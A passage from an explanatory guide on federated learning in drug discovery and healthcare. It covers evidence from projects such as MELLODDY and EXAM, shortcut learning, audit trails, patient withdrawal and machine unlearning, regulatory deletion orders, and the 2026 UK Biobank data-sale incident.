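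A model can also have a good ranking score when its predicted risks are wrong. If it gives 100 patients a 30% risk of sepsis each, about 30 of them should develop it. This match between predicted and actual risk is called *calibration*. A model trained mostly at hospitals where sepsis is common may correctly rank patients at a hospital where it is less common but overstate their risk, so doctors there would treat too many people. The steward can usually correct this with a local adjustment, but only after checking each hospital separately.

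Test results from small hospitals are uncertain. If 5% of the smallest hospital's 1,000 patients had sepsis, it has 50 cases, and a test set with a fifth of them has 10. Detecting one more of those 10 raises the detection rate by 10 percentage points. The steward should repeat the test with different splits of the data and report the range, because a single result from 10 cases could show pooling helping or hurting by chance.

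### MELLODDY

MELLODDY, a project in which ten drug companies trained models together from 2019 to 2022, made the most demanding of these comparisons. Its models predict from a compound's chemical structure how the compound will behave in laboratory tests (assays). According to *MELLODDY* (2022), the companies' confidential data included more than 2.6 billion results on over 21 million compounds, from more than 40,000 assays. That averages about 260 million results per company, so each already had plenty of data to train its own model.

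MELLODDY extended a form of multi-task learning across companies. In multi-task learning, one model learns many assays at once, and patterns from one assay can help it with another. *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* (Oldenhof, Ács and colleagues, 2024) describes the platform, which used cryptography to combine the companies' updates after every training step.

MELLODDY's researchers measured improvement by how much of the remaining distance to a perfect score the federated model covered:

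improvement = (federated score − own score) ÷ (1 − own score)

Suppose a company's own model scores 0.70 on an assay, 0.30 short of a perfect score. A 4% improvement closes 4% of that gap, which adds 0.04 × 0.30 = 0.012, so the federated model scores 0.712. Reading the 4% as an ordinary percentage increase would wrongly give 0.728.

This measure lets a company compare easy and difficult assays because it accounts for how little room an assay that starts at 0.95 has to improve. But it also makes small changes near the top look large. A rise from 0.980 to 0.984 counts as a 20% improvement, although chemists might never notice it. Stewards should report both scores alongside the measure.

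All ten companies gained from federation, but the gains were modest. Each gain was a total across a company's classification models (which sort compounds into active and inactive), its regression models (which predict a number, such as the strength of an effect), or both. A company could therefore gain overall while its predictions for hundreds of assays got worse.

The gains were markedly larger for safety tests and for *pharmacokinetics*, or how the body absorbs, distributes and removes a drug. Companies run broadly similar tests of these properties on compounds from all their projects, so the results probably carry over between companies more easily than results on a particular disease target. Adding more data, including rough results from mass screening, kept improving the models, but by less and less. The federated models also seemed to make usable predictions for a wider range of compounds,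 which matters to chemists about to make new ones.

### Five companies' protein structures

A 2026 project in the AI Structural Biology network reported much bigger gains. Its *co-folding* models predict the three-dimensional shape of a protein together with the drug molecule attached to it. Chemists use these shapes to decide how to change the molecule so that it fits the protein better.

AbbVie, Astex, Bristol Myers Squibb, Johnson & Johnson and Takeda continued training OpenFold3, an openly available model, on their private structures. According to Apheris' *A new operational standard for industrial federation*, the companies first agreed on a common data format, quality thresholds and a way to split their data blind, so that one company's training structures would not appear in another's test set. Each company then checked its own data. Training took nearly a month on 80 high-end AI chips,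 16 at each company.

The companies trained on 20,167 structures and tested on 1,056 others. Apheris, which ran the project, used two scores. The *interface* score measures how closely the predicted distances between atoms where the drug meets the protein match those in the real structure, and a prediction passes at 0.8 out of 1. The *pose* score lines up the predicted and real binding sites and measures the average distance between the drug atoms' predicted and true positions. A prediction passes if that distance is within 2 ångströms, a little more than the length of a typical bond between two carbon atoms.

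Apheris published the results for the starting model and the federated one, and the network's web page, Apheris' *AI Structural Biology (AISB) Network*, adds the federated model's lead over the strongest public model tested. Subtracting that lead gives the middle column:

| Share of test structures that pass | Starting model | Strongest public model | Federated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interface | 35.6% | About 41% | 52.1% |
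| Pose | 28.9% | About 36% | 46.8% |

The pooled model improves on the starting model by 16.5 points for interfaces and 17.9 for poses, or about 174 and 189 more structures out of 1,056, which is far too many to be due to chance. But a company that had not joined could have downloaded the strongest public model, and the pooled model's lead over that one is smaller, at about 10 or 11 points.

Apheris also reports that the federated model beat every model trained on a single company's data. This comparison matters most to a company deciding whether to join, but the network's page gives no figures for it. Private data can help a great deal even without partners. Apheris' *Co-folding models that hold up on your targets* describes continuing OpenFold3's training on just ten structures of one human protein. The model's predictions improved on 17 other structures of the same protein, and the computing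 cost less than $100. Some of the 16.5 points may therefore come from private data of any kind, and the rest from pooling.

### Why this gain is larger than MELLODDY's

The two results use different measures, but the gap remains after converting them. On MELLODDY's measure, the rise from 35.6% to 52.1% covers 16.5 of the 64.4 points between the starting model and a perfect score, or about 26%. Starting from the strongest public model, it is about 19%. Both are well above a 4% improvement, though the comparison is rough because one project scored how well its models rank compounds and the other counted predictions that passed a threshold. Thresholds can exaggerate progress, since a failure becomes a pass when the error in a drug molecule's predicted position falls only from 2.1 to 1.9 ångströms.

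Most of the difference probably comes from the projects' different baselines. MELLODDY compared the federated model with models trained on a company's own large collection. The protein project's published figures start from a model that had never trained on the companies' structures, so they combine the gain from using any private data with the gain from using five companies' data instead of one's.

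Public data on drugs bound to proteins is also scarce. The Protein Data Bank, the main public archive, holds more than 240,000 structures, but only about 10,600 contain an approved or experimental drug. The companies' 20,167 structures therefore roughly tripled the number of relevant examples. MELLODDY's members, by contrast, were adding to collections that were already huge, where extra data helps less.

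The protein result could also be weaker outside the five companies. All 1,056 test structures came from the same companies that supplied the training data, so no company was held out of training. Apheris warns its customers that accuracy depends on how closely a target resembles the training data. A sixth company working on unrelated proteins might gain much less. The five could estimate that gain by training a version of the model without one company's data and testing it on that company's structures.

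Some private models may be stronger than the best public one. Isomorphic Labs, Google DeepMind's sister company, announced in February 2026 that its private system had more than doubled the accuracy of AlphaFold 3, the best-known public model of this kind, on a difficult benchmark. A member that can license such a system can compare the pool with it too.

Both drug results come from past data, so the companies already had the right answers when they scored the models. Singhera and colleagues place this kind of evidence at the lowest of four levels. The higher levels are laboratory experiments that confirm a model's predictions, forecasts made before the outcome occurs, and validation for a regulator against criteria fixed in advance.

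The network's next project may show which explanation of the large gain is right. AbbVie, AstraZeneca, Bristol Myers Squibb and Johnson & Johnson are training a model to predict how tightly a drug binds to its target, using structures as well as measurements of activity. This task is much closer to MELLODDY's. If the members compare the shared model with their own models and the gains are again large, the structures probably help in a way that test results alone did not.

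Pooling can't supply experiments that nobody has done. According to BioCentury's *Federated learning tests its limits in drug discovery* (2026), for example, the whole industry has too few measurements of pharmacokinetics in living animals or people and too little evidence that drugs work in patients. MELLODDY's good results on pharmacokinetics are compatible with this, because companies can run quick laboratory tests on thousands of compounds but can afford to study only a few in animals or patients.

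### Results from hospitals

The best-known early success in medicine is EXAM, a model that twenty institutions around the world trained during the COVID-19 pandemic. It predicts from a patient's chest X-ray, blood tests and vital signs how much oxygen the patient will need one and three days later. Dayan and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* in 2021 that the federated model's average score was above 0.92, 16% higher than the average for models trained at single sites. The single-site models must therefore have averaged roughly 0.79. On MELLODDY's measure, federation closed about 60% of the gap to a perfect score, so comparing the published 16% directly with MELLODDY's 4% would badly understate the difference between the two projects' gains.

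The researchers also tested EXAM outside the group that trained it. At the largest independent site, it identified 95% of the patients who would need a ventilator or die within 24 hours, and correctly ruled out those outcomes for 88% of the others. The gain from pooling was probably large because many hospitals had seen few severe cases when the project began, and a partner's records help most in that situation.

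The glioblastoma project, the other standard example, measured its 27% gain against the starting model. That comparison doesn't show whether the shared model beats one that a large cancer centre could train on its own patients, which is what such a centre would want to know.

Recent clinical projects have compared shared models with members' own, with mixed results. The shared anal cancer model predicted survival clearly better than the only single-centre model it was tested against. The shared children's radiotherapy and stained-tissue models gave small or inconsistent gains over the sites' own models.

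Larger networks are now in place. In 2025 the Cancer AI Alliance launched a federated platform that links four American cancer centres, with money and technical help from companies including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA. Dana-Farber, one of the four, calls it the first scalable platform of its kind for cancer research. The US National Cancer Institute has also built a network among several centres and, according to NCI's *federated learning*, wants the work to pay for itself. These launches show that large hospitals can agree to federate. Comparisons like the ones above are still needed to show whether the models are better, and a network that hopes to fund itself from revenue has a particular reason to publish them site by site.

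### Results from banks

Swift, the cooperative that carries payment messages between banks, reported in 2025 on fraud-detection experiments with 13 financial institutions. In one experiment, a model trained on several institutions' data through federated training was twice as effective at spotting known frauds as a model trained on a single institution's data.

The data consisted of ten million artificial transactions, so this is evidence that the software works and much weaker evidence about real fraud. The designer of artificial data decides what the frauds look like and how many banks each one passes through. If the designer spreads every fraud across several banks, a model that learns from several banks will do better. Real criminals also change their methods once banks start catching them.

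A bank should also ask about false alarms before it accepts a claim like "twice as effective". Suppose 1,000 of the ten million payments are fraudulent. One model catches 300 and wrongly flags 10,000 honest payments, while the other catches 600 and wrongly flags 40,000. The second catches twice as much fraud but gives investigators about four times as many alerts. It is more useful to compare how many frauds each model catches when both are limited to the number of alerts that staff can handle.

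### Live federations and simulated ones

Most evidence on federated learning comes from simulations, in which researchers split one dataset and treat each part as a separate hospital. In a 2024 review in *Cell Reports Medicine*, Teo and colleagues found that only 5.2% of 612 studies of federated learning in health care, or about 32, applied it in real life. The review covered papers up to August 2023, and projects have gone live since, so the share may be higher now.

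A simulation does allow the comparison with central data that real federations usually can't make. Manjah, Remacle and colleagues, in *Personalized Federated Framework for OMOP-CDM MultiHospital Data*, a 2026 poster, predicted which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. They divided MIMIC-IV, the research database that the memorisation studies also used, into simulated hospitals, once very unevenly and once more evenly. They repeated the exercise on artificial records. The figures are average scores, with the worst site in brackets:

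| | Uneven division | More even division | Artificial records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each site's own model | 0.762 (0.717) | 0.731 (0.716) | 0.680 (0.669) |
| Federated averaging | 0.806 (0.757) | 0.842 (0.839) | 0.696 (0.685) |
| Federated, with some layers private | 0.831 (0.822) | 0.841 (0.836) | 0.680 (0.673) |
| Central copy | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.75 |

Plain averaging recovered about 86% of the gain that a central copy would have given over the sites' own models with the more even division, but only about 45% with the uneven one. Letting each site keep some layers private helped most where the sites differed most, and raised the worst site from 0.757 to 0.822. On the artificial records, the same method added nothing to the average, and plain averaging recovered less than a quarter of the possible gain.

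These figures probably overstate how well federation works, because all of MIMIC-IV comes from one hospital in Boston. The simulated hospitals therefore share a laboratory, software and recording habits. Dividing the patients unevenly varies the patient mix between sites, but it doesn't reproduce differences in how real hospitals record data, such as the unit used for lactate. Manjah and colleagues state this limitation and are setting up a trial across real sites.

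NVIDIA's *Training Federated AI Models to Predict Protein Properties*, a tutorial for its federated software, shows a similar gain, with average accuracy rising from 78.8% for local models to 81.7% for the federated one. A steward can use such examples to check that an installation works, but they are a poor basis for telling a hospital's board what to expect.

### Sites that gain nothing

A large hospital may gain little from pooling because it already has all the records it needs. A specialist hospital such as the liver centre may end up with a worse model because its patients differ from those at the other sites.

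Members can limit the damage by agreeing that each site will use the shared model, a personalised version of it or its own model, whichever does best on that site's patients. The site must choose the model using different cases from those it uses for the final score. Otherwise it will tend to pick a model that did well partly by chance, and the reported score will be too high.

The members should also decide before training how large a gain would justify pooling the data, because after a year of work people are inclined to call any improvement a success.

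### Models that learn a hospital's habits

A model can score well by recognising where a patient was treated. In a 2018 *PLOS Medicine* study, Zech and colleagues trained a program to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from two American hospital systems. About 34% of the X-rays from one system showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% from the other. The images also differed in small ways unrelated to the lungs, and a program could identify which system an image came from more than 99.9% of the time.

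A model trained to detect pneumonia on X-rays from two hospital systems scored 0.931 on new X-rays from those systems, but only 0.815 on X-rays from a third. Ranking patients from the first two systems by hospital alone scored 0.861. Some of the model's apparent skill came from distinguishing between the two hospitals, which doesn't help it detect pneumonia elsewhere.

Pooling data from several hospitals lets a model use the hospital an image came from as a shortcut to the diagnosis. A model trained at one hospital can't gain by recognising the hospital, because every image comes from there, but it may learn to recognise a department or a portable scanner, which hospitals use for patients too ill to move. Federated training doesn't prevent the problem, because a hospital with many pneumonia cases still sends back updates that push the model to associate its images with pneumonia. Singhera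 and colleagues warn of the same problem in laboratories, where models can learn the effects of instruments, reagents or individual operators as if they were biology.

Scoring each hospital separately exposes much of the problem. A model that only recognises the hospital scores exactly 0.5 within it, because it gives every patient there the same rank. If a model scores high when the steward ranks all the hospitals' patients together but much lower within each hospital, it is probably using this shortcut. The steward can also train a small program to guess the hospital from the images. If the program succeeds and disease rates differ widely between hospitals, each hospital should train on a similar mix of ill and healthy patients, and the steward should treat the score at a hospital left out of training as the main result.

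### Subgroups that averages hide

Even a separate score for every hospital can hide a group of patients for whom the model fails. In 2020, for example, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues described a program that detects a collapsed lung on chest X-rays. It scored 0.87 overall, but 0.94 among patients with a chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition, and 0.77 among patients without one. The program had partly learned to detect the tube, so it did worse on untreated patients, the ones doctors most need it to find.

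Data from more hospitals wouldn't fix this, because hospitals everywhere insert chest drains. External validation might not reveal it either, since X-rays from an outside hospital would also show drains. Someone who knows the disease has to think of the group and label it.

The steward should therefore ask clinicians to name the groups that matter before anyone sees the results, and should include patients who have not yet had treatment. Few sites will have enough cases to judge the model's performance on a group by themselves, but a federated pool can add up counts without moving records. If each of the three sepsis hospitals has eight test patients with both sepsis and liver disease, each can report how many the model missed, and the steward can judge the model on 24 cases. Although that is still a small number, 15 misses would be enough to justify withholding the model from those patients.

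## Keeping an audit trail and handling withdrawn data

Members who test a shared model site by site will eventually find a site where it fails. To find the cause, the steward has to know which data and settings produced that version. The steward needs the same information when a patient withdraws her record, because nobody can identify all the patients in the training data from the model's parameters. Both tasks depend on an audit trail of records that staff make at the time and that nobody can later change without detection.

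### What an auditor must be able to reconstruct

An auditor should be able to start from a model and find which version of which data trained it, under which permission, with what code, and who ran the training. The auditor should also be able to start from a patient's record and find every model that trained on it and every place that received one of those models. The second search is harder with most current systems. According to *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026), these systems either document data in detail without protecting the documentation from changes, or protect logs that leave out individual records.

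The audit trail also has to continue after training. In *From Data Stewardship to Model Stewardship*, Rozenblit (2026) argues that accountability should follow the model as well as the data, and asks who the steward is when five health systems supply the training data and fifty use the model.

Gorkhali and Shrestha recommend keeping a record of every round of federated training that lists the model version, sites, software, settings, each site's results and the approval. The sample entry below builds on their list and covers the liver centre's part in one round of the sepsis project.

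| Field | Example | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Sepsis 2.0, round 12, built on round 11 | Which model is this, and what did it start from? |
| Data | Liver centre, extract 4, 1,000 records, hash a93f… | Which version of which data trained it? |
| Patient list | Hash 51d0…; the hospital keeps the list | Was a particular patient included? |
| Permission | Ethics approval 114, valid to 31 March 2028 | Did the hospital have the right to train that day? |
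| Code and settings | Software package 3.2; two passes over the records | Could someone repeat the training? |
| Privacy and averaging | No masking or noise; weighted average | Who could see the update, and how did it enter the shared model? |
| Result at the site | Ranking score 0.64 | Did the model work for this hospital's patients? |
| Person and time | Hospital data manager, 4 May 2027, 14:10 | Who ran it, and when? |
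| Approval | Steward's committee: testing only | What may members use this version for? |
| Sent to | Three member hospitals | Where would a recall notice have to go? |
| Previous entry | Hash e07b… | Has anyone changed an earlier entry? |
| Signatures | Hospital and steward | Who vouches for this entry? |

The data version has to cover the hospital's own preparation steps. If its staff change how they convert lactate readings, the training data changes even if the patients are the same. The record of permission needs an expiry date because some permissions expire. The EDPB factsheet *Scientific research* (2026) describes a network of university hospitals that limits patients' broad consent to five years.

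The shared log contains no patient names or numbers. The hospital keeps the list of patients in each extract and logs only the hash of the whole list, so it can't alter the list later without anyone noticing. Logging a plain hash of each patient's number would be a mistake, because anyone could hash every possible number and look for matches.

*AuditWeave* (2026) describes a reviewer who asks to see the evidence behind one conclusion, in order, with assurance that nobody changed the record. A steward can rehearse this once a year by picking a model and a patient at random and timing how long staff take to trace each. The log also has to last as long as the models do. The EU's AI Act requires companies that sell high-risk systems to keep their technical documentation for ten years after a system goes on the market.

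### Making the records hard to alter

The steward can put a hash of each entry into the next one. If somebody later changes the permission in entry 40, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 41. Updating entry 41 to match creates the same mismatch with entry 42, and so on up to the latest entry.

This doesn't stop a steward who holds the only copy from rewriting it, since software can recalculate the whole chain in seconds. A digital signature helps. It is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce and anyone can check with the matching public key. If the liver centre signs every entry about its own data, the steward can't rewrite those entries without the centre's key.

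Signatures don't reveal that someone has deleted the last few entries, so the members should also hold copies of the log, or at least of its latest hash. If a steward rewrites or drops entries, the steward's hash will then differ from the members'.

The software industry already uses these methods. *AIREP* (2026) lists signed records of each step in building a program, public logs of the certificates that identify websites, and outside witnesses. A small pool can manage with less. For example, three hospitals would get most of the benefit by emailing each other the latest hash every evening.

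An auditor usually can't check an entry by repeating the training and looking for an identical model, because training involves random choices and computers can round numbers differently from one run to the next. *SciCheck* (2026) proposes fixing the training plan in advance and committing to a saved copy of the model after each pass over the data. A steward with a small model could more simply agree with the auditor beforehand on how far the scores of a repeat run may differ.

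### A platform at five institutions

Permissions can expire during a project. Most federated software checks them only at the start, so a hospital whose ethics approval has lapsed can go on contributing unnoticed and put the whole study in breach. *Building Privacy-and-Security-Focused Federated Learning Infrastructure for Global Multi-Centre Healthcare Research* (Zhang, Kreuter and colleagues, March 2026) describes a platform called FLA3 that checks permissions before each round. It confirms that the study is still approved, that the hospital's membership is valid, and that the hospital's role allows training rather than only evaluation. If any of this information is missing, FLA3 refuses the request.

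FLA3 records every decision in an append-only log and signs it if the operator has set up a key. It made the expected decision on all 47 test requests, some of which had missing, malformed or duplicate details. The team behind FLA3 wrote both the rules and the tests, and warns that rules written by hand may misread a regulation. Two of the team work for Flower Labs, whose software FLA3 extends.

The team installed the platform at five institutions in the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, India and The Gambia, but live training across them was still awaiting approvals. The clinical evaluation used a simulated federation instead. The researchers took 54,446 blood samples from an English study of donors, treated the 25 donation centres as separate sites, and trained a model to detect iron deficiency from a routine blood count. The average score rose from 0.845 for the centres' own models to 0.872,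 the same as for a model trained on a central copy of the data. The installation therefore shows that the software runs under four countries' rules and behind hospital firewalls, but not yet that its audit trail works in a real project.

The signed records cover who asked to do what, for which study, when, and what the platform decided. The fields Zhang and colleagues list don't include the version of the data or the patients in it, so a hospital would need its own lineage records to handle a withdrawal. The decision software runs only on the central server. Whoever controls that server and its key could alter a record and sign it again, so the hospitals have good reason to keep copies. FLA3 also doesn't check whether an approved hospital's update is sound.

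### A framework for the US health department

Ryan, Leaphart and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Governance Framework for a Public Repository of Artificial Intelligence Training Datasets*, approach the same problem through policy. They wrote it for the US health department, though it isn't the department's official position. It concerns a public collection of de-identified datasets, and it calls for:

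- access logs that someone can audit;
- a version history for each dataset;
- an account of how patients gave consent, including how they learned that their records would train AI;
- secure destruction of data by fixed dates;
- a governance audit at least once a year, with a public report.

FLA3 excludes a hospital on the day its approval expires, whereas the framework relies on users honouring an agreement and on a yearly review to catch those who don't. But the framework covers the start of the audit trail much better, because contributing institutions must document where their data came from and what patients knew.

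The audit trail is weakest once a user downloads the data. NORC acknowledges in the companion report that open access leaves no direct way to track who uses a dataset, and that controlled access relies on recipients' honesty and self-reporting. The report has no rule for models already trained on a dataset when its owner withdraws it.

### One withdrawal, step by step

Suppose the patient whom the liver centre transferred to the largest hospital no longer wants her data in the sepsis pool, and she tells the liver centre.

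1. The centre asks what she wants to stop. She may object only to new projects, or she may also want the pool to erase her data.
2. It asks the other members to look for her. The largest hospital has a second record under a different number, which a search of the centre's own files would miss.
3. Both hospitals remove her record from their current extracts, give the extracts new version numbers, and put her on a list that blocks her from later ones. Without that list, the next routine export would put her back.
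4. The steward searches the log for every model version that trained on the older extracts.
5. It notifies everyone who received her data or those models.
6. The members decide what to do with each model.
7. The centre tells her what it has removed, and which models that trained on her record are still in use.

If removing a person's record changes the test data, nobody can reproduce the model's earlier scores exactly. The steward should keep those scores and note how many cases were removed.

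A case from Poland shows what happens when step 5 is impossible. *Pediatric Clinical Images Without Consent* (Bujek, 2026) describes a medical professional who in 2023 recognised himself in clinical photographs taken when he was a child. The photographs had appeared in more than 40 editions and reprints of textbooks, and in slides and online courses, and nobody could find evidence of consent. Poland's Patient Rights Ombudsman ruled in August 2025 that their continued circulation violated patients' rights, but libraries and online collections still offered them in 2026. No institution knew where all the copies were or had the authority to recall them.

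### What to do with models already trained

The patient's record is gone after step 3, but the models trained on it are unchanged. The members have four options:

| Option | Main cost | Can anyone prove the removal? |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the model as it is | Her influence on the model remains | There is no removal to prove; the log can show that later versions exclude her |
| Retrain without her record | Training and testing again at every site | Best evidence available, if the auditor trusts the log |
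| Approximate unlearning | Less computing, but a new version to test | Not from the model's answers; a few methods carry a mathematical guarantee |
| Retire the model | Doctors lose a working tool | Only for copies that the steward can trace |

*Machine unlearning* means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain records. Retraining from scratch without those records does this exactly. Retraining a sepsis score with few parameters might take an evening, but the five drug companies would have to repeat almost a month of computing on 80 chips. Every new version also needs testing at each site, and perhaps a regulator's approval.

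Exact removal takes less computation if the steward splits the data into parts, trains a small model on each and combines their predictions. If the sepsis pool were split into ten parts of 1,000 records, one withdrawal would mean retraining one small model instead of all ten. But most of the saving disappears as withdrawals accumulate. After 20 withdrawals spread at random, the chance that a given part has lost no records is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, so the steward would expect to retrain almost nine of the ten models. Each small model would also learn from only 1,000 patients, which is the problem that led the smallest hospital to join a pool.

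When a whole hospital leaves, saved copies of the model can help. If the hospital joined in round 40 of 100, the steward can go back to the copy from round 39, made before the hospital contributed anything, and rerun the later rounds without it.

Approximate unlearning adjusts the finished model instead, for example by training it a little longer on the remaining records. In *FedCARE* (2026), a federated method of this kind scored 82.21% on a standard set of images, against 82.52% after full retraining. An attack designed to identify the removed images did about as well as guessing.

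Most of these methods have done worse on tougher tests. In *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026) randomly chose which batches of examples to train on and then remove, and which to leave out from the start. A program examined the finished model and guessed which batches had been used in training. From the program's success over many runs, the team calculated a minimum for ε, the measure used in differential privacy, which here describes how far the model can differ from one retrained without the removed data.

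Two data-removal methods with mathematical guarantees produced very small values on the test. One of them returns to an earlier saved model and continues training without the removed data. The common shortcuts, including extra training on the remaining data, often produced values above 50, when even a value of 8 guarantees almost nothing. A small value means only that this test found no trace of the removed data, and the experiments used images and Shakespeare's text, not health records.

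Evidence about a single deletion is weaker still. *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (Zhou, Zhu and Liu, 2026) found that a model's answers can look as if data were gone when nothing inside the model has changed. An auditor with access to the parameters may not do much better. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (2025) cites earlier work showing that a dishonest operator can evade checks based on the parameters alone, or even on how they changed during training. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) compares eleven existing methods for language models and finds that none meets all four of its criteria, which include evidence of deletion that a user can check.

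Unlearning can also harm patients whose records remain in the training data. According to *Auditing Approximate Machine Unlearning for Differentially Private Models* (2025), most approximate methods failed to protect the removed and the remaining records satisfactorily.

*Federated Unlearning in Edge Networks* (2026) explains that the coordinator of a federated pool can't reach the data, so it has to estimate a record's effect from the model updates and may not remove all of it. Hospitals could do the unlearning themselves, but many methods need the record to remove its influence. The liver centre would have to lock the patient's record away until the unlearning was finished, then delete it. Deleting the record first, as a careful data manager probably would, rules out some of these methods.

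When one patient withdraws from a large pool, the most defensible choice is usually to keep using the current model, exclude her data from the next version and announce a date for that version. Evidence from large health-record models supports this, since they showed little sign of remembering individuals. The case for retraining at once is much stronger when the model is small or personalised, or when tests show that it repeats rare patients' histories. A patient might fairly complain that the current model still uses what it learned from her, and the pool's only good answer is that it told her this would happen before she joined.

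### What the rules require

Under the GDPR, withdrawing consent doesn't make earlier training unlawful. A patient can also demand erasure, and the hospital must tell everyone who received her data about the erasure unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. Researchers may refuse if deletion would probably make the research impossible or seriously impair it. The EDPB wants them to read this exception narrowly and decide case by case. A hospital could rarely argue that losing one record in 10,000 seriously impairs a project, though it might argue that retraining a very large model does. The guidelines behind the factsheet are a draft, and the board asked for comments on the right to erasure, among other subjects, according to MLex's *Input sought on EU guidelines for science data processing* (2026).

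In an EDPB example, a research institute studies the history of a piece of software using a Merkle tree, a structure of linked hashes in which any change to an old entry is detectable. A developer who has changed their first name asks the institute to erase the old one, and the institute may refuse because altering the history would defeat the purpose of the research. This example doesn't justify putting patients' details in a log that nobody can edit. The institute was studying the history itself, whereas a pool's log is only a tool, and the steward can easily keep personal details out of it.

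Other rules also don't apply withdrawals retroactively. An opt-out under the European Health Data Space doesn't affect existing permits. American privacy rules let a hospital rely on what it did before a patient revoked her authorisation. UK Biobank lets volunteers choose between ending contact and ending all further use of their data, but tells them that it can't remove their data from analyses that researchers have already done. None of these rules clearly requires a steward to retrain a lawfully trained model after one withdrawal, although this may differ if the model itself contains the person's personal data.

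### When an authority orders a model deleted

The best-known orders to delete models come from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, and concern companies that allegedly had no right to use the data. The law firm Mintz (2024) traces the remedy to the FTC's 2019 case against the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. The FTC ordered the deletion of any algorithms that originated "in whole or in part" from data taken illegally from Facebook users. In 2021 it gave the photo app Everalbum 90 days to destroy any models built with improperly collected user data.

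In 2022 the remedy reached health data when WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to destroy algorithms built on information its Kurbo app had collected from children without parental permission. CyberScoop reports a similar settlement with an education technology company the following year. *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement*, a legal study, finds that other enforcers and litigants have since adopted the remedy and widened its scope.

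If the liver centre had no right to share its 1,000 records, an order with the "whole or in part" wording would cover the shared sepsis model, even though the other 9,000 records were lawful. The steward would need the log to identify the affected versions, and enough saved material to rebuild the model without the centre's records. The FTC has little power over non-profit hospitals, but it does have power over the companies they share data with. In Europe, the EDPB's 2024 opinion on AI models lists erasing the model among the measures a privacy regulator can order.

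A recent American case suggests that a regulator may get little proof that a company has deleted data and the models trained on it. In 2014 the dating site OkCupid gave user photos to Clarifai, a facial-recognition company. Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026) reports that Clarifai deleted three million photos and the models trained on them after the FTC settled with OkCupid in March 2026. According to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos*, the settlement brought no financial penalty, the FTC did not accuse Clarifai of wrongdoing, and Clarifai certified the deletion itself. That certification is the only public evidence that the models are gone.

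American regulators may now use the remedy less. On the day of that settlement, FTC commissioner Mark Meador said people see deleting data and algorithms as among "the more extreme measures", though all options remained open, according to Law360's *US FTC could be headed away from data deletion remedies*.

### What an audit cannot show

An audit covers only what happened inside the system that kept the log. If a researcher copied an extract to a laptop and trained a model at home, the log would show an ordinary download or nothing at all. Proving that nobody kept a copy of a deleted model is even harder, because an auditor can inspect only the places on the steward's list.

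The most important limit is that hashes and signatures show only that a record hasn't changed since someone logged it, not that it was true. A perfect audit trail for the glioblastoma project would have shown Site 48's tumour outlines arriving on time, with a valid permission and a matching hash, even though they were wrong. The stroke table from Kaggle would also pass, because a file from an unknown source can be hashed like any other. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), which is about proving mathematically how a model was trained, calls such proof "hollow" without credible claims about the data.

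Even accurate health records can mislead because, as Rozenblit points out, they reflect the habits of the place that made them, including its billing incentives and how its staff document care. A hospital that tests aggressively for sepsis will record more of it than a similar hospital that doesn't, and an auditor couldn't tell from the log which kind of hospital the data came from.

An auditor can also trace a few entries past the log to the doctors' notes and the laboratory's own results. This would catch a unit error or a mistyped diagnosis, but not a case where a doctor mistook another illness for sepsis and wrote the notes accordingly.

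## Preventing misuse of the data and of the models trained on it

An audit trail can show who opened a pool's records, but it doesn't prevent misuse. Misuse takes three main forms, and a control that works against one may not work against the others.

| Misuse | Example | Main controls |
|---|---|---|
| An approved user passes the data on | A researcher exports patients' records and offers them for sale | Personal accounts, checks on every file that leaves, audited deletion |
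| An approved user pursues a forbidden purpose | A company uses records from a cancer study to set insurance premiums | Review of each project, comparison of results with the approved plan, fines |
| Someone turns a useful model to a harmful end | A model built to screen out poisonous drugs helps somebody look for poisons | Limits on training data, tests before release, control over who can run the model |

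### The UK Biobank listings

On 14 April 2026 an anonymous researcher, presumably in China, warned UK Biobank that its volunteers' data was for sale on Xianyu, a consumer marketplace owned by Alibaba. The board's inquiry, published in June, gives the fullest account (UK Biobank, 2026). Staff found more than 160 listings from about 100 sellers. Most offered either help with analysis or summary statistics that anyone can download for free. Three appeared to offer records of individual volunteers, and one of those described data on all 500,000 volunteers, including coded diagnoses.

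Staff traced the data by matching the sellers' samples to what UK Biobank had issued to particular projects. Any steward can prepare for such tracing by giving each project its own patient codes.

- One listing led to the Second Xiangya Hospital. Its lead researcher said that a postgraduate who was not registered on the project had logged in with a colleague's credentials, exported the data and put it up for sale.
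- Another led to Tongji Hospital, where a temporary employee had done much the same through a registered researcher's account.
- The third is still unexplained. A screenshot in the listing matched a project at Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital, whose partner was the China-Japan Union Hospital. But the dataset that Chao-Yang's lead researcher later examined matched a different project, led by a hospital in Shanghai.

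UK Biobank closed its research platform to all users on 23 April, the day a minister told Parliament about the incident. Early accounts blamed three institutions. By June UK Biobank had banned four and was questioning others, including a university whose project data seemed to appear in a training company's teaching materials.

The health records listed for sale on Alibaba contained no names or addresses. However, the minister said they might include month and year of birth and data on lifestyle and mental health, and could not promise that nobody was identifiable (Hallam 2026, *UK: Health data listed for sale on Alibaba in China*). UK Biobank knows of no volunteer who has been identified without their own help. Luc Rocher of Oxford University says two facts about a person can be enough to find their record in leaked data, citing a test by *The Guardian* in which the volunteer cooperated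 (quoted in Science Media Centre, *expert reaction to the Oversight Committee report into data security at UK Biobank*). The test is good evidence that an acquaintance could look someone up, but weaker evidence that a stranger could put names to the whole dataset.

UK Biobank believes that nobody bought the data, but this is limited reassurance because Xianyu only carries the advertisements and sellers deliver the data by other means, such as a cloud drive. A contractor working for UK Biobank obtained five datasets connected with the listings, and one appeared to hold individual records, so at least one seller could apparently supply such data.

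### How the records left the platform

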